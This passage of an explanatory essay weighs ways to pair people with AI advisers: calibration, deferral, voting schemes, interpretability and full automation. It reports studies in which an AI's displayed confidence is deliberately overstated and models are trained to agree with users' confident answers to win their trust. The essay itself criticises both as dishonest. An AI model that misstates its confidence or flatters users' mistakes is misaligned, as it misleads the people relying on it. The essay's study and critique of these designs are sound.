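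The evaluator can test attention in the same trial by varying the AI's accuracy, the reward or the time allowed. Extra time alone may not be enough. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people and an AI were each right about 60% of the time when working separately. The experimenters then set the time for each case according to the AI's confidence. Together, they were right 61% of the time, no better than people alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did significantly worse than people who didn't. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

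## Choosing and training a model for the person who will use it

An organization choosing between models can test each one with its own users to see which leads to the best decisions. If none of these teams of user and model does well enough, a developer can change the model's cut-off, the confidence it displays or its training, or change how cases are divided between the user and the model.

### Comparing every option on the same cases

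The evaluator first asks people like the eventual users to decide a set of cases without help, then runs every candidate model on the same cases. This shows how often each model is right when people are wrong. The evaluator then guesses how often people will accept right and wrong advice, and uses both to roughly rank the teams of person and model. Only the best few models then need a trial, in which the evaluator assigns users to models at random.

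The evaluator then compares the unaided person, each model alone and each team of person and model by their average payoff minus the cost of people's time. The best choice may be to withhold the model's advice or to let the model decide. The option with the top score needs a second test on new cases, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck. If five models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the top score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

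The blood-vessel study in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. Its 58 participants already played an online game in which volunteers look for stalled vessels in videos of mouse brains to help Alzheimer's research. Each participant judged 40 videos alone and later 40 with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers grouped participants by their unaided accuracy.

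| Participants | Alone | AI alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group (16) | 51% | 75% | 67% |
| Middle group (33) | 68% | 75% | 74% |
| Highest group (9) | 88% | 75% | 88% |

If only accuracy matters, the AI should replace the lowest group, and the highest group can do without it. In the middle group, the team and the AI were about equally accurate, so using the AI alone would be better because it saves people's time.

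An evaluator can also withhold the AI's advice on some kinds of cases. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study might have done better if they had seen the AI's estimate only when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Kong and colleagues' formula gives a first guess at how accurate an AI must be before its advice is worth showing, and how accurate it must be before it should decide alone.

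### Putting the mistakes where people can catch them

Many models produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a cut-off. A developer can lower the cut-off without retraining the model, but while this catches more real problems, it also causes more false alarms. The blood-vessel study compared three versions of the AI that were all 75% accurate but differed in how they balanced catching real problems against avoiding false alarms.

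| Version of the AI | Stalled vessels it caught | Flowing vessels it recognized | All participants, alone → with AI | Middle group, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% → 72% | 66% → 70% |
| Few false alarms | 55% | 95% | 66% → 72% | 68% → 72% |
| Few misses | 95% | 55% | 68% → 77% | 70% → 80% |

On their own, participants recognized 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. The version with few misses therefore helped them with the stalled vessels they often got wrong, and it made most of its mistakes on flowing vessels, which they were better at recognizing. They agreed with 32% of its wrong advice, compared with 52% for the version with few false alarms.

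The evidence that this improves decisions is weak. Across all participants, decisions did not differ significantly between the three versions. The researchers report a significant difference within the middle group, but only eight people in that group used the version with few misses, and they were already the most accurate before they saw any advice.

The best balance also depends on how common the problem is. Half of the study's videos showed stalled vessels, but players of the actual game see four flowing vessels for every stalled one. If participants identified each kind as accurately in that mix as they did in the study, teams using either of the unbalanced versions would be right about 79% of the time. The version with few false alarms would be right 87% of the time on its own. The version with few misses would still be the better choice for helping people decide if missing a stalled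 vessel is worse than raising a false alarm.

### Exaggerating the model's confidence

People often ignore good advice that sounds unsure. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried to correct this by overstating the AI's confidence. Participants answered questions with two options, such as which period a painting came from, then saw advice and could revise their answers. They did so only about half the time.

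The researchers trained two small neural networks on several thousand of these responses. One predicted whether a person would react to the advice, and the other predicted how far the person would move. The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would produce the best final answers. This adjustment never changed which answer the AI recommended, but it made even near toss-ups look fairly certain. In an example from Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), 70% confidence was displayed as 80%.

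In a new experiment with 50 people for each of four tasks, overstating the AI's confidence raised accuracy by about 2% to 6% compared with showing the original confidence. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with British participants, the gains were 8.5% for paintings and 1.7% for identifying cities. The "AI" was the averaged answers of earlier participants. It was right on 78% to 90% of questions, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%, so almost anything that made people accept more advice would have helped. Overstating the confidence of an adviser who is worse than the user would probably do harm.

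One objection is that the display is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead users and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. In Stanford HAI's account, Zou replies that some errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision. That is true, but false confidence also prevents a careful person from deciding well. Under the accept-or-solve rule, for example, the physician should accept answers with at least 75% confidence. If the screen shows 80% when the true figure is 70%, she accepts the answer and earns 0.4 on average instead of the 0.5 she would have earned by solving the case herself.

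The benefit may also fade. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, but someone who sees outcomes for months may learn that the model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and discount all of its answers. An evaluator could test the honest alternative of telling people how often the model was right when earlier users disagreed with it at that level of confidence.

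### Matching the model's confidence to the person's

Even accurate confidence scores can be hard to use. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a person who is always at least as willing to act when the model's confidence or their own is higher. They prove that for some decisions such a person can never find the best policy, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Here is an invented example with 200 patients:

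| | Model shows a 40% chance of disease | Model shows a 60% chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thinks disease is unlikely | 30 of 50 are sick | 15 of 50 are sick |
| Physician thinks disease is likely | 10 of 50 are sick | 45 of 50 are sick |

The model is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients in the first column and 60 of the 100 in the second are sick. The physician's opinion is also informative, because 55% of the patients she suspects are sick, compared with 45% of the others. The best policy is to treat the groups with 30 and 45 sick patients, which gives 150 right decisions. But among the patients she thinks are healthy, this means treating those with the lower score. If she takes a higher score as a stronger reason to treat, the best she can do is treat only when both she and the model suspect disease, which gives 140 right decisions.

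This can happen when she has information that the model doesn't. Perhaps she knows that most of the patients in the top row take a drug that reverses the meaning of a blood test the model uses.

The remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. The model would then show 60% and 30% for the patients in the top row, and 20% and 90% for those in the bottom row. The physician could treat everyone above 50% and get all 150 right. This requires the physician to give her opinion before she sees the model's prediction, and the developer to have enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

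Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn at random, saw an AI's probability and could then change their guess. The researchers varied how well players' confidence aligned with the AI's by controlling which cards players saw.

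When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two groups with the better fit ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the group with the worst fit. But the groups had also seen different cards, which may have affected how willing they were to change their minds. A cleaner comparison kept the cards the same and adjusted only the AI's confidence. Even in a game designed to show the effect, this raised the share of best guesses by just 2 percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for players whose first guess was already the best one.

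### Training on what people miss

A developer can also give more weight in training to the cases that people find hard. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, point out that people may then ignore the model on those cases, where it could help. People tend to trust an AI that agrees with them when they feel sure, and a model trained with little weight on the easy cases will often disagree with them there.

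The simulated user keeps any answer they are confident about. Otherwise, they accept the model's advice with a probability equal to the fraction of their confident answers that the model agrees with. For example, if the model agrees with 60% of those answers, the user has a 60% chance of accepting its advice in each remaining case.

To keep this trust, Amin and colleagues train two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers where people are confident, and the other learns to give correct answers where people are not confident. For each case, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model is more confident. The table gives the results for pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, which people classified correctly 65.1% of the time without help.

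| Adviser | Model alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained on what people miss | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between agreeing and correcting | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports that switching brings a gain of up to 9% relative to the standard model's team, or 6 percentage points.

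The third and fourth models were less accurate than the standard one but were better advisers, by under 2 points. The switching system had a much larger advantage, but it was also by far the most accurate on its own, so much of its success may come from its accuracy. It would have done even better without the user. Amin and colleagues had also stopped training early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute.

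The honesty objection applies here too, because a model trained to agree will endorse people's confident mistakes. This does no harm in the simulation, where confident users never change their minds, but a real physician who was about to reconsider could take the agreement as confirmation. None of these advisers has been tested with real people, so a trial is needed to show whether people respond as the simulation assumes.

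### Dividing the cases, or voting on them

A system can assign each case to either the person or the model, instead of advising the person. Online platforms often have a model remove obviously prohibited posts and people judge the ambiguous ones. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad is to give a case to the person if the person is more likely than the model to be right.

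It is hard to estimate the person's chance of being right from the data the system has. Suppose a model is right for 80% of a group of patients whose data look alike. The physician is right for 95% of those she has treated for years, who make up half the group, and for 55% of the others. Her average is 75%, so the system assigns every patient to the model and gets 80% right. Assigning her the patients she knows would raise this to 87.5%, but nothing in the system's data identifies them. Letting her claim cases partly solves this, but she then has to judge correctly when she is more likely than the model to be right.

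Another approach is to collect independent judgments and combine them. Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

When there are two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote of two people and a model. If each person is right with probability pH, the model is right with probability pA and their errors are independent, then:

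accuracy = pH² + 2 pH (1 − pH) pA

With a physician who is right on 70% of cases and a model that is right on 80%, the result is 82.6%. That is higher than the 75.4% she reached with the model's advice when she accepted right and wrong advice at typical rates, but lower than the 88.8% she reached when she was unusually good at recognizing right advice.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by pairing up people's unaided answers in ten existing datasets. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points overall. When the first person was wrong and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who received the AI's advice in such cases adopted it about half as often. The tree caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

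The comparison favors the tree because the tree uses more labor. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised people had no such help. A fairer trial would give both methods the same amount of human time. A hospital could reduce the cost by having junior doctors make the first judgment and using a senior doctor only when they disagree.

Both methods depend on how well people decide without help. In the hotel-review data, where people did barely better than chance, the tree did worse than advice with an explanation in three of the seven comparisons.

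Other rules combine the person's and the model's answers by using how confident each one is. People and models differ in how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In image-classification data, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* found that the gain from combining a person and a model rose from 2.1% to 5.8% as the difference between them in this ability grew. An evaluator who plans to combine judgments should therefore measure this ability as well as accuracy.

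### Whether to give up accuracy for interpretability

Some researchers argue for models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules. Researchers disagree about whether this means giving up accuracy. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that a trade-off is always necessary. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offenses had similar error rates on data from one Florida county.

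Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team improved the predictions by much more when they could understand a model, because this helped them find faults in the data.

She also argues that an interpretable model can lead to better decisions even if it is no more accurate. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to allow for that separately. A judge who sees only a score may not know whether it already accounts for the seriousness of the crime, which would be clear if the judge could read the model's rules.

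Rudin's argument is strongest for records with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. No short list of rules can do what a language model does. COMPAS is also a weak model to compare against, because experts designed it by hand. However, Rudin cites other studies in which simple and complex models predicted new arrests about equally well.

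In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London defends prioritizing accuracy when a simpler model would be less accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and he argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the risk.

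Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), reply that preferring accuracy can be just as deadly. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it, and clinicians may reject a system they can't understand.

Suppose clinicians working alone are right on 80% of cases. An opaque model is right on 90%, but only half of clinicians use it, while an interpretable one is right on 86% and nine in ten use it. If those who use a model accept all its answers, average accuracy is 85.0% with the opaque model and 85.4% with the interpretable one. But if 60% of clinicians used the opaque model, perhaps after seeing its record, average accuracy with it would rise to 86.0%.

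Hatherley and colleagues also argue that clinicians may be justified in preferring a model they understand, because opacity makes people more likely to reject good advice. They establish that accuracy doesn't guarantee better patient outcomes, but not that interpretability improves them. The experiments described earlier give little reason to assume it does, although most tested explanations added to opaque models.

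The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because London objects only to accepting lower accuracy without evidence of a compensating benefit. A trial in which the interpretable model led to better decisions would be such evidence. They still disagree about what to do when nobody has run that trial. In that case, the interpretable model is the better choice if both models are equally accurate. If it is clearly less accurate, London's default of using the more accurate model seems right, because the loss of accuracy is known and the benefit is only hoped for.

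### When the model is far better than its user

The strongest objection to this approach is that it fits the model to a person who may no longer be needed. Suppose a model is right on 99% of cases, a physician is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the physician is right and the model wrong on 7, while the model is right and the physician wrong on 297. Even if she catches all 7 of the model's mistakes, she has to accept its answer in at least 291 of those 297 cases to be more accurate than the model alone.

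A weaker model would not solve this. With a model that is right on 90% of cases, a physician who always knew whether to trust the model or her own judgment would reach only 97%. A less accurate model may keep her attentive, or its mistakes may be easier to recognize, but choosing it makes sense only if she and the model together can then beat the best model alone. Otherwise the organization should let the best model decide, at least on the cases where its advantage is large.

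This reply assumes the organization is free to automate. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable, and that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against letting unexplained models decide on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

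A physician who must accept nearly every answer from the model is responsible in name only. The hybrid confirmation tree includes a person's independent judgment in every decision, but with the 99% model and these physicians it would be right on only 90.6% of cases, making over 8 more mistakes per 100 cases than the model alone.

The 99% figure also comes from past cases, and the model may do much worse when conditions change. Rudin describes an X-ray model that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, so it could fail in a hospital that labels its images differently. During the 2018 California wildfires, a machine-learning service rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, an error that anyone who saw the ash on their car could have corrected.

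An organization that automates decisions therefore needs to keep checking the model. If the organization establishes the correct answer for 500 randomly chosen cases a month, it will almost certainly notice if accuracy falls from 95% to 90%.

People may also have information that never reaches the model, such as how a patient looks or what a relative said. In an automated system, someone has to be able to enter that information or take over the case.

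People who stop making decisions may also lose the ability to make them, and then nobody can take over if the model fails. Berger and colleagues compare this to satellite navigation, whose users learn their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. People who accept advice all day may lose the ability too, so this risk is a stronger reason for regular unaided practice than for choosing advice over automation. Physicians could decide a random share of cases before seeing the model's answer, which would also provide the unaided decisions needed to compare the next set of models.
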